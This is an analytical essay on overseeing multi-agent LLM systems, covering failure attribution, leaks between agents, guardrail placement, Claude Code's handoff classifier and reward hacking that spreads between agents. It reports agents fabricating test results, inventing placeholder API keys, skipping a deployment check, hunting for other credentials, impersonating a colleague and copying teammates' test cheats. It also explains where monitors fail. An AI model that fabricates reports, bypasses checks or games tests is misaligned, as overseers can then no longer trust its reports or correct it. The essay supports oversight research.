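The experts judged this by reading the logs and visiting the websites the agents had used. It took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The annotators of a newer benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), had similar trouble, so the decisive step is partly a matter of opinion. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect.

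### A test that never took place

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* goes step by step through a trace from the MAST collection in which an orchestrator reads a warning and carries on. The trace comes from HyperAgent, where the orchestrator is called the planner and delegates to a navigator, an editor and an executor. The task was to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that made a slider block the other controls in its window.

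After the editor changed the code, the planner asked the executor to test it. The executor wrote and ran a script, but the script opened a window that somebody has to operate by hand, so the only output was a message about fonts. The executor noted this, yet its report still listed the steps of a manual test, concluded that the fix worked, and ended with the sentence "The above output is just an example."

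The error entered when the executor put a real observation and an imagined result in the same report. The planner thanked the executor for "running the test and providing the results", declared that the solution "has been tested" and ended the task. No agent had tested the fix, though it may have been correct.

The disclaimer was in the planner's context, so an overseer reading the planner's transcript would have had it too. The human labels for this trace are "disobeying the role specification" and "withholding information", which describe the subagents' behaviour but not the planner's decision to accept the report. The researchers suggest linking every claim that something was tested to an execution record that the planner reads directly, and preventing the task from ending until the required test has run.

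### Evidence that nobody used

The same study examined 95 failed runs: 29 from Magentic-One, 59 from CaptainAgent and 7 from the MAST collection. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form. It recorded the origin (the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure) and the symptom (the step at which the failure showed in the final output or the run ended). It also recorded any evidence against the error that appeared before the symptom, and what the agents did with it.

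Errors in the Who&When runs began early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run. That was about 18 steps in Magentic-One and 5 in CaptainAgent, so there was usually some time to act. The most common origin (42%) was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications. In some of these, an agent gave a tool a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", and the tool reported success. A fifth of the CaptainAgent runs failed from the start because the manager gave its team a garbled or different task.

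In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of those the evidence was there when the error entered. Agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued unchanged, like the verifier that noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. These 60 runs are 88% of the 68 with evidence.

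In 29 runs (31%), an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem. The flag usually came from the agent that had made the mistake or from its orchestrator (17 runs), and rarely from another agent (3 runs). In 14 more runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up. Magentic-One flagged problems more often than CaptainAgent (41% of runs against 25%), because its orchestrator checks on every turn whether the team is repeating itself.

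Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. So an orchestrator can react to every warning and still fail if it treats a wrong belief as a lack of progress.

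The finding that no response removed an error is weak evidence that agents can't repair errors, because the definition of an origin nearly guarantees it. If the agents had fully repaired an error, it would not have contributed to the failure, and Claude would have recorded a different origin. Agents did repair some errors. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin later than the human experts' decisive step. In most of these, the experts had labelled a genuine mistake that the agents later fixed, and a different mistake caused the failure.

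The figure of 7 runs in 68 has a similar problem, because both collections leave out the runs that agents rescued. Suppose 1,000 runs each contain an error and evidence against it, and agents act on the evidence in 900 runs and save 889 of them. Of the 111 runs that fail, agents acted on the evidence in 11 and did nothing in 100. A researcher who sees only the failures will find that agents acted in about 10% of them, the same share as in this study, even though agents acted in 90% of all runs.

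To estimate how often agents miss errors, researchers have to start from errors rather than failures. The study cites one benchmark that does this, *CUA-Recovery*, which puts computer-using agents into 2,250 desktop states with a verified error. The agents recognized at most 44% of the errors. These were not hierarchical systems, but the result suggests that neglecting evidence is a weakness of agents and not just a product of studying failures.

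A simple model in the study shows how much such neglect can cost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error in it has a 5% chance of failing beyond repair. If nobody ever corrects anything, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agents have a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error, about six in ten survive. With a chance *r* of repair per step and a chance *b* of irreversible failure, the probability that repair comes first is

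r / (r + b) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) ≈ 83%.

The numbers are illustrative, but the formula shows why speed matters. A repair rate adequate for a research question may be too low for a payment, because *b* can be close to 1 on the step that releases the money.

### Whether another reader would have noticed

Even when an orchestrator fails to act, others may have been able to. For each of the 95 runs, Claude listed every kind of control that would have detected the error and could have acted on it, then chose the most direct one.

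| Control | Runs in which it would have reached the error | Runs in which it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
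| Rules applied to actions while the system runs | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Coordination protocol | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separating data from instructions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoints | 1 (1%) | 0 |

The judge ranks first because it reads evidence that the agents had but did not use. A task contract records the goal, the limits and the standard for success, so that they stay the same when the plan changes. Recording sources was most often the direct remedy because a system that stores no claim without a source would have rejected most of the fabrications. Rules on actions had few harmful actions to stop, since no agent acted on a shared or outside system in 92 of the 95 runs. They might rank higher in other settings.

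A judge also needs to know what to check. Claude assigned the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 of the runs. The underlying errors were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. The verifier would have had to ask for a source to catch a fabrication, and compare the agents' task with the user's request to catch a corrupted handoff. Telling a reviewing agent to "check the work" doesn't specify either of these checks.

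These judgments were made in hindsight, and nobody reran the systems with the controls in place. Claude marked only 38 of its 95 records as high confidence, and people have not yet checked a sample of them. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the human experts' decisive step in 52 of 88 Who&When runs. This gives some support to its judgments about where the errors were, but not to those about which controls would have stopped them.

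To test how well an independent reader does on Who&When, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. They tried three methods: having it read the whole log at once, having it read one step at a time until it found a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. In the results below, GPT-4o did not know the right answer to the user's question, which is the usual position of an overseer.

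| Method | Agent, CaptainAgent | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, CaptainAgent | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

None of the methods beat random guessing at finding the step in CaptainAgent runs. When the researchers included trials in which GPT-4o had the right answer, the best average accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. In the longest Magentic-One runs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, found the step in at most 13.8% of Magentic-One runs. All these readers also had an advantage over a real overseer because they were told that the run had failed.

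However, an overseer rarely needs the exact step. Someone deciding whether to hold a payment only has to notice that two account numbers don't match. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the labelled one, a judge that read the whole log at once succeeded in 43% of Magentic-One runs. A judge that is poor at finding the exact step could therefore still catch many errors, but its low accuracy makes the 74% figure look like an upper limit.

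Newer methods do better, though how much better is uncertain. *DeFA* (2026), which connects each step to its sources and later effects, was more accurate than a simple step-by-step reader on the text runs of a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro. The simple reader found the exact step where the error occurred in 66% to 72% of cases. But the failures in Who&When Pro are artificial. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed. This gives a more certain label than an expert's opinion, but a single error inserted into an otherwise sound run is probably easier to find than a natural one.

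On the original collection, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method found the step at fault more accurately than the methods it was compared with, but every method was still much worse at finding the step than the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites TRAVERSE, a set of 2,518 human-annotated runs in which the best of six frontier models found the first mistake less than a third of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether models lack this ability or encode the answer internally without expressing it. If they encode it, better methods could help overseers even without better models.

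### Going back to before the error

Noticing an error only helps if someone can still correct it. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error began would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to state that other agents shared. Checkpoints rank last in the table of controls for another reason, which is that they allow a rollback but don't show when one is needed.

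Even 35 is probably too optimistic for systems that act on the outside world. In another trace the researchers describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of some code. Instead of looking for Turner, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", wrote to a different colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's state would have ended the waiting but left the account renamed, and a released payment is much harder to reverse than a changed name.

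### Answers that no agent wrote

An overseer who reads only final answers often gets no sign of trouble. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72 of the 95 failed runs gave a wrong answer, and the other 23 gave none. The proportion was similar in *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, where about 75% of failures were responses that looked plausible but were unusable and triggered no error message.

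Some of the wrong answers came from the experiment's script rather than an agent. The 95-run study repeatedly found the same ending in the Magentic-One runs. While the orchestrator was assessing the team's progress, the model provider's content filter rejected its request, which ended the run. The script then printed a line marked "FINAL ANSWER". A text search that did not rely on Claude's annotations covered all 184 Who&When runs. It found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), 25 of which ended with such an answer, and in none of the CaptainAgent runs.

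Premise 4 cannot hold in such a run, because the orchestrator has stopped and the overseer doesn't know it. In the payment example, the orchestrator might crash while a subagent was still looking up bank details, and the harness might then send the manager the message "forty payments ready for your approval" in the orchestrator's place. The manager would have no reason to doubt it. The orchestrator's transcript would show the problem immediately, since it would end with an error and would not contain that message.

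The human experts who labelled these 25 runs blamed the orchestrator in 4 and another agent in 21, mostly WebSurfer. They may have been right that WebSurfer had made a mistake earlier, but each label records only an agent and a step, so it cannot represent a fault in the harness. A method that learns to blame WebSurfer for a rejected request will therefore score well on this part of the benchmark. This confusion is easier to prevent than most failures in these collections. Developers can have the harness report the crash and mark any text it wrote itself.

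## What an overseer at the top can and cannot see

As those crashed runs show, what an overseer at the top notices depends on what they read and when. They can read the final answer, read the orchestrator's whole transcript, or approve each delegation before the subagent starts.

### Reading the final answer

In the payment example, the manager reads "forty payments ready for your approval" and a total. From these, the manager can catch an error that makes the result look wrong. Reid and colleagues describe an invented company whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and another agent then orders materials for ten times the real demand. A manager who saw a total ten times last month's would probably ask about it.

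A single wrong account number leaves the total unchanged, so the manager wouldn't notice it. Attaching the full list of payments would help if the manager had a trustworthy list to compare it with. But the attached list would look the same whether the banking subagent was waiting for approval or had already released the money.

Agents can also break rules without affecting the final answer, for instance by giving each other information they don't need. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario typically includes 29 fields of sensitive data, and the task requires about three of them. An agent that schedules appointments, for example, needs a patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. A run counts as leaking if any field outside the permitted few appears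 in the final output, in a message between agents or in their shared memory.

Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as an orchestrator with one subagent. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs, which Li and colleagues replayed in their work on constraint drift.

| Where the leak occurred | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Single agent: final output | 43.2% |
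| Two agents: final output | 27.2% |
| Two agents: messages between them | 68.8% |
| Two agents: shared memory | 46.7% |
| Two agents: any of the three | 68.9% |

Anyone who compared only the final outputs would conclude that delegation had improved privacy.

Checking only final outputs would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked in a study by El Yagoubi and colleagues. Of the 4,979 runs, 68.9% leaked, and 2,076 leaked only outside the final output. They write that the check misses 41.7% of violations, but this understates the problem because it divides those 2,076 runs by all runs, including those with no leak.

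The share of leaks that an overseer would miss by checking only the final output varies by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in only 28% of runs, but its final output was clean in 88% of those. Mistral Large leaked in 96% of runs, and its final output was clean in about half of them. A clean final output was still better evidence of a leak-free run for Claude, which had leaked elsewhere in about a quarter of such cases, compared with 93% for Mistral Large.

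How serious these leaks are depends on how far a company trusts its own agents. The definition of a leak is strict, and El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that agents can breach policy by sharing too much inside a system without any outsider seeing the data. The models are also old by now. The frequency of leaks may depend heavily on the setup, because a separate test of four agent frameworks, without attackers, found leaks between agents in only 28% to 35% of runs. They attribute the higher rate in the main experiment to its simulated attacks, but their breakdown gives a rate of 69.3% for scenarios without an attack and 66.3% for those with the strongest attacks, so something else must explain the difference.

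Li and colleagues' replay showed that filtering the final output leaves internal leaks in place. El Yagoubi and colleagues instead filtered the messages and shared memory in 120 scenarios, which reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents legitimately needed the filtered data.

### Automatic checks on the first and last agent

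Some software for building agent systems also places its standard checks at the two ends of a run. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer toolkit, an automatic check is called a guardrail. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains where each kind runs:

- An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in the chain.
- An output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output.
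- A tool guardrail runs only on the tools to which the developer has attached it.

In the payment system, an input guardrail would check the manager's request and an output guardrail would check the final message. Neither would check the banking subagent's request to release the batch. OpenAI warns developers about this and advises them to put a check next to any tool that has side effects.

An input guardrail can also act too late, because by default it runs at the same time as the model to reduce waiting. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails* reference, the agent may already have used tools by the time the guardrail stops the run. Developers can make the model wait for the guardrail instead. Tool guardrails don't cover the toolkit's built-in tools for operating a computer or running shell commands. If the banking subagent used the built-in computer tool to click through the bank's website,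 no tool guardrail would run.

OpenAI's toolkit also lets a developer mark a tool as needing human approval. The run then pauses whenever any agent requests that tool, even an agent several layers down. The manager would get the approval request even if the orchestrator had not passed on the approval rule.

Other frameworks apply checks at different levels. In Google's ADK, a developer can attach a check to a single agent or tool, or register a plugin once to cover every agent, tool and model call in the workflow. In Deep Agents, a LangChain product, each subagent can have its own approval settings, which override the main agent's, according to LangChain's *human in the loop* page. An overseer who looked only at the orchestrator's settings could see that payments require approval without realizing that the banking subagent's settings remove that requirement.

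### Reading the orchestrator's transcript

The orchestrator's transcript adds the handoffs it wrote and the reports it received. In AgentLeak, this would have been enough to find nearly all the leaks in the table. There were only two agents, so every message between them was to or from the orchestrator, and every leak in shared memory came with a leak in a message or in the final output. AgentLeak is therefore good evidence against relying on final answers, but little evidence against relying on the transcript. However, the transcript doesn't show the subagent's tool calls, and in a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents unnecessarily sent sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios.

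In the payment example, an overseer reading the transcript could see that a handoff omitted the approval rule, or that two reports gave different account numbers for the same supplier, but not that a report of "awaiting approval" was false.

Long transcripts are also tedious to read, and people may miss what is in them. Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, proposes an interface that shows a human overseer the state of the task instead of the messages. Zhou's argument is that the effort of directing several groups of agents grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. The human should therefore deal with goals and leave the coordination to an orchestrator. OrchVis works in four steps:

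1. The user describes a task, and the system turns it into a tree of goals with success conditions that software can check. The user can correct these before any work starts.
2. The orchestrator assigns the goals to subagents. The interface hides this step unless the user asks to see it.
3. While the subagents work, a verifier compares their results with the success conditions and flags conflicts, such as an outbound flight that clashes with an evening show.
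4. The user opens a panel that shows which subagents are involved in the conflict, and chooses a repair. Only the affected parts of the task pause.

The verifier reports whether each goal has been achieved, along with a score:

S = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints).

Hard constraints are requirements, soft constraints are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. Adding the two scores is risky for a rule like the manager's. Suppose the payment task has four hard constraints, including the approval rule, and four soft ones, with λ = 0.5. A run that pays before approval but meets every other constraint scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. A run that meets all the hard constraints but only one soft constraint scores 1 + 0.125 = 1.125. An overseer who went by the score would prefer the run that broke the approval rule, so the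 yes-or-no result has to take priority.

The emphasis on goals can also hide violations of the user's instructions. Zhou wants to hide the agents' actions once they have achieved a goal, which is sensible if the user cares only about the outcome. But "Pay nothing before I approve" restricts when the agents can pay, and an early payment can still produce the right outcome. The interface would reveal the violation only if the success conditions required approval before payment and the verifier checked the bank's records rather than the subagent's report.

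Zhou did not evaluate OrchVis and leaves benchmark tests and user studies to future work. OrchVis may make a complicated run easier to follow, but there is no evidence yet that people who use it catch more errors.

### Watching the orchestrator's "internal states"

Another proposal is to look for signs of trouble in what an orchestrator writes privately. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) recommends monitoring orchestrators' internal states, arguing that good output can conceal a distorted system. The evidence comes from 365 runs with groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some groups had a visible leader, some had an orchestrator hidden from the other agents, and some had neither. Fukui also varied whether the agents received long ethical instructions.

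Each group did one of two tasks. In the first, a simulated housing facility made increasingly coercive demands, and finally told the group to choose a member to send out into freezing weather. In the second, the group reviewed a software specification, which in most runs contained three planted errors. Agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write a monologue that only the researcher could read.

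Fukui's main measure for the first task is a "Dissociation Index":

DI = z(monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words).

Monologue is the share of the group's actions that were private, and the other two terms count keywords. Each z is the number of standard deviations between a run and the average run. With the ethical instructions in place, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than groups with a visible leader (Hedges' g = 0.975).

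Much of this difference may come from the prompt. Monologue made up 43.7% of the hidden orchestrators' actions, compared with 11.2% for the agents working under them. Fukui had told the hidden orchestrators, "Your statements are not directly visible to members," which gave them little reason to speak publicly. Judging by the published averages, the orchestrator alone accounts for about half of the difference in monologue between the groups with hidden and visible leaders.

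The other agents wrote more monologue than agents in leaderless groups (11.2% against 6.1%), even though both had the same basic prompt. However, the other agents also received anonymous notices that team policy had been updated, while the leaderless groups received none. The notices themselves may have affected the agents more than the hidden authority behind them.

The index is also hard to interpret. A group's dissociation score rises when agents use more protective words, but the paper's title presents suppressing protective behaviour as a danger, and a second index, for "collective pathology", rises when agents use fewer protective words. Any change in protective language therefore makes one of the two indices worse.

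The preregistration gives less assurance than it could. Fukui registered the hypotheses on March 15, 2026, one day after collecting the data for the first task but before analysing any of it. The plan included the comparison between hidden and visible leaders but not the largest effect in the paper, the orchestrator's own retreat into monologue, which Fukui labels exploratory.

In the second task, Fukui counted keywords to decide whether a group had found an error. By this measure, all 125 groups with a faulty specification found at least one error, whatever their structure. Fukui takes this as evidence that perfect output can hide internal distortion. But all 60 groups with a clean specification also used at least one of the keywords, though fewer on average. Fukui also measured dissociation in one task and output in the other, so the experiment can't show whether a "dissociated" orchestrator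 works well or badly.

I don't think this experiment supports monitoring how much an orchestrator writes in private. It mostly shows that a model's role affects where it writes, and doesn't connect that to any harmful action. An overseer may still learn something from an orchestrator's reasoning, such as why it trusted one account number over another, but only by reading what it wrote.

### Approving delegations, and what to ask for in them

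An overseer who approves each delegation can restore a missing approval rule before the banking subagent opens the portal. Most of the constraint losses recorded in MasDrift occurred at the first handoff, so that is a good place to check. However, approving the handoff does not stop a subagent that has the rule from ignoring it and paying.

The overseer can also ask the orchestrator to organize the work differently. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this helps. It compared single agents with teams in which a project manager, the orchestrator, divided a programming task among eight coders. The coders couldn't message one another but shared a folder of files. Every agent in a team used the same model. The study covered five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to a preview of Mythos, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

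In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program can do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so meeting the first target means treating at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs $1,445 per patient on average. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches, so it shows how the agents resolved the conflict.

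The other programming task, a news recommender, had a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Its safety score was the share of the 50 recommended articles that were not misinformation.

Ordinary teams scored lower than single agents on both tasks, but the gap varied by model and task. With Mythos Preview, it was about 59 percentage points on sepsis and only 3 on news. With Sonnet 4.6, it was about 1 point on sepsis and 14 on news. An overseer therefore can't use a model's general ability, or its results on another task, to predict how much safety a team will lose.

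Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the estimated percentage-point gain in the safety score over an ordinary team, across all five models.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document written by the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
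| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Combining a safety lead with a document was the most reliable approach, and raised the average score for every model on both tasks. On news, it recovered about two-thirds of what the teams had lost. A safety lead without a document worked very well on sepsis for some models, but not for Opus 4.1, and made no statistically significant difference on news. The gain from the group chat on sepsis was not significant either.

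More supervision by the manager did not reliably help. In one version, the manager had to approve every coder's work, and in another, coders had to take any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do. Neither closed the gap on sepsis, and neither did having coders review one another's work, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The safety lead was different because the manager made one coder responsible for the finished program and let that coder change any file. The manager improved safety much more by assigning responsibility and writing down the requirements than by checking the work.

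Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the safety of the whole to others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, saw it cause harm and tried to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's estimated advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9 on sepsis, but only from 12.4 to 10.4 on news, so diffusion of responsibility explains much more of the gap on sepsis. The document seems to work differently, since it hardly changed how often agents tested the sepsis program. It probably made them more cautious in their own parts of it.

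The researchers also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. They added an ethics lead with authority over the team but outside the chain of delegation. With Opus 4.1, this raised the proposals' ethics scores, which a language model assigned, above those of a single agent. Other models showed smaller gaps between teams and single agents to begin with.

In the payment example, an overseer could ask the orchestrator to make one subagent responsible for the whole batch, with access to the others' work and the authority to hold a payment, and to give all three subagents the manager's rule in writing. The orchestrator's transcript would show whether it had done both. These steps would probably help with problems that fall between two subagents' jobs, such as conflicting account numbers. It is less clear that they would prevent an early payment, because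 Srinivasan and colleagues studied how teams balance two conflicting goals, not whether they obey a prohibition.

If no agent tests the finished program, its mistakes won't appear in the orchestrator's transcript or in any coder's. In the ordinary sepsis teams, an agent saw the finished program cause harm in only about 27% of runs on average. On news, the figure was about 7%, and with Mythos Preview it was zero. Some of the remaining runs may have had no serious harm to find. To find any harm the agents missed, the overseer has to run the program on patient records.

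## What watching the subagents adds

An overseer who reads the banking subagent's full transcript can find out whether it paid early without relying on the subagent's report. The overseer can be a person or a program, which is called a monitor and is often another language model.

### What a report leaves out

A subagent's report usually describes the attempt that worked and leaves out the ones that failed, though the failures may matter more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agents. In one, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A subagent that did either could truthfully report that it had finished the job,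 but someone reading its transcript would see the error and what the subagent did to get around it.

Reports can also omit actions outside the brief. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) covers 64 runs of coding subagents, each instructed to work only in its own copy of a project, install nothing and stay off the network. Each subagent reported only through its final message. After each run, without relying on that report, a script compared the changed files with a list of permitted ones and looked for forbidden changes, such as new software dependencies. But an action such as sending data over the network may leave no trace in the project's files, and a monitor would then need the transcript to find it.

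The transcript can also show where a claim came from. If the bank-details subagent copies an account number from an old letter, the transcript shows it opening the letter, while the report may contain only the number. Anthropic describes a similar case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A summary that said only "Job cancelled" would have hidden the fact that the agent guessed which job the user meant.

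### Why a delegated task looks authorized

The natural standard for a monitor to judge an agent's actions against is what the user asked for, but the request at the top of a subagent's transcript comes from the orchestrator. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes this in its definition of a multi-agent system, where every agent has its own trace and the orchestrator is the user in a subagent's trace.

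If the handoff tells the banking subagent to "complete the batch", a monitor that sees only that subagent's transcript has no reason to flag the early payment. The payment looks less suspicious the more closely the subagent follows the handoff.

Giving the monitor the user's original request would help, and the request is usually short, so it adds little to what the monitor has to read. The monitor would still have to work out which parts of the request apply to which subagent. For example, the instruction to leave out disputed invoices matters to the invoice subagent but is hard to check from the banking subagent's transcript.

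### Checking a handoff at both ends

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called the classifier reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. It mainly reviews tool calls, but when an orchestrator delegates a task, it also compares the task with the user's request before the subagent starts. It runs again when the results come back. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, new interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default.

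When the orchestrator delegates a task, the classifier checks the delegation and can deny it. Anthropic added this check because, inside the subagent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so tasks "look fully authorized". At delegation, the classifier still has the user's messages and can detect that the orchestrator chose the task. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and escalates to the user. The classifier also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

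The check on the way back exists because a subagent with a harmless task can go wrong after it starts, for instance if it reads a web page where an attacker has planted instructions. Before the subagent's report reaches the orchestrator, the classifier reviews the subagent's full history of actions. If it finds a problem, Claude Code delivers the report with a security warning in front of it.

This second check is weaker because it relies on the orchestrator to act on the warning, and agents in failed runs often had evidence of an error and carried on. The warning also arrives after the subagent has finished, when a payment made early in its run may be impossible to reverse. A warning is still a reasonable choice at that stage, because discarding the report wouldn't bring the money back and would deprive the orchestrator of whatever was sound in it. The classifier also reviews individual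 tool calls inside the subagent, and that review is meant to stop the payment itself.

How well the outbound check protects the manager's rule depends on how the handoff is worded. "Complete the batch" contradicts "pay nothing before I approve", and the classifier has both texts, so it should deny the delegation. A handoff that reads only "enter these forty payments in the portal" omits the rule without contradicting it. The manager did want the payments entered, so a check of whether the user intended the task may well let it through. If the subagent then releases the batch on its own initiative, the monitor inside the subagent doesn't have the rule either, but it may still block the release because Anthropic tells the classifier to treat anything an agent chooses on its own as unauthorized.

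In deeper trees, the first check matters most. Anthropic runs the same pipeline recursively, which suggests that a check on a subagent's own delegations treats the orchestrator's handoff as the user's message. A rule missing from that handoff would then be missing from the standard for every check below it. If the rule survives the first handoff but disappears at the second, the check can compare the second with the first. In the MasDrift case involving a child's immunization record, for example, the orchestrator passed on the prohibition, but its subagent then delegated with empty messages.

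Auto mode also lacks one advantage of reading transcripts, because its classifier can't check whether an agent found a value in a document or made it up. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's prose. Anthropic removes the results because attackers can plant instructions in them, and the prose because the agent could use it to talk the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier would detect the banking subagent releasing a payment far more easily than the bank-details subagent using an old letter.

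Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, but neither its original description nor its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives separate results for the handoff checks. The published figures therefore don't show how many bad delegations the outbound check stops, how many good ones it blocks, or how often an orchestrator changes course after a warning.

### When every subagent obeys its brief

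Even a perfect monitor of each subagent can miss a violation that arises from the way the orchestrator divided the work. Suppose the orchestrator gives these instructions:

- The invoice subagent marks an invoice "approved" if it matches the purchase order.
- The bank-details subagent adds an account number to every approved invoice.
- The banking subagent pays every approved invoice that has an account number.

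All three do as they were told, and the company pays forty suppliers without the manager having approved anything. In the invoice subagent's brief, "approved" meant that two documents agreed, but the banking subagent could not know that. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists this kind of gap among many others, warning that a failed precondition can pass unnoticed when one agent checks it and another acts on it.

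*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* puts the general point in terms of what a monitor can infer. Let τ⁽ʲ⁾ be the trace of subagent *j* and h the harm. It is possible that

τ⁽ʲ⁾ ⊭ h for every *j*, but τ⁽¹⁾ ∪ … ∪ τ⁽ᵖ⁾ ⊨ h,

where ⊨ means "entails". No single trace establishes the harm, but all of them together do. The benchmark is about people who deliberately split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, but an orchestrator can do the same by accident. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* concludes that the orchestrator's trace is the natural place to watch for this, because it contains every piece that the orchestrator sent out.

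In the payment case, even the three subagents' transcripts together would not be enough. They show that "approved" never meant the manager's approval, but none contains the manager's rule. The orchestrator's transcript contains the rule and all three handoffs. This is a strong argument for watching the orchestrator as well as the subagents, and for letting one monitor compare their transcripts. However, if a subagent belongs to another company, the overseer may not have its transcript.

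### Influence between subagents

Subagents can also affect each other without going through the orchestrator, especially when they share files. *The Orchestrator's Tax* describes four subagents working on the same code. While others were still writing, one of them set aside all unsaved changes in the project and then restored them. Nothing broke, but the subagents' separate assignments gave no protection against this interference.

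Bad behaviour can spread through shared work too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to particular tests. Agents could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report that the task was impossible, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

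In most team experiments, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions. The harness labelled code in this file "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures seem to come from teams whose cheats arose on their own, so the difference may be partly because some problems were easier to cheat on. Vaid also directly set the number of accepted cheats in the file, which gives a cleaner comparison.

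| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

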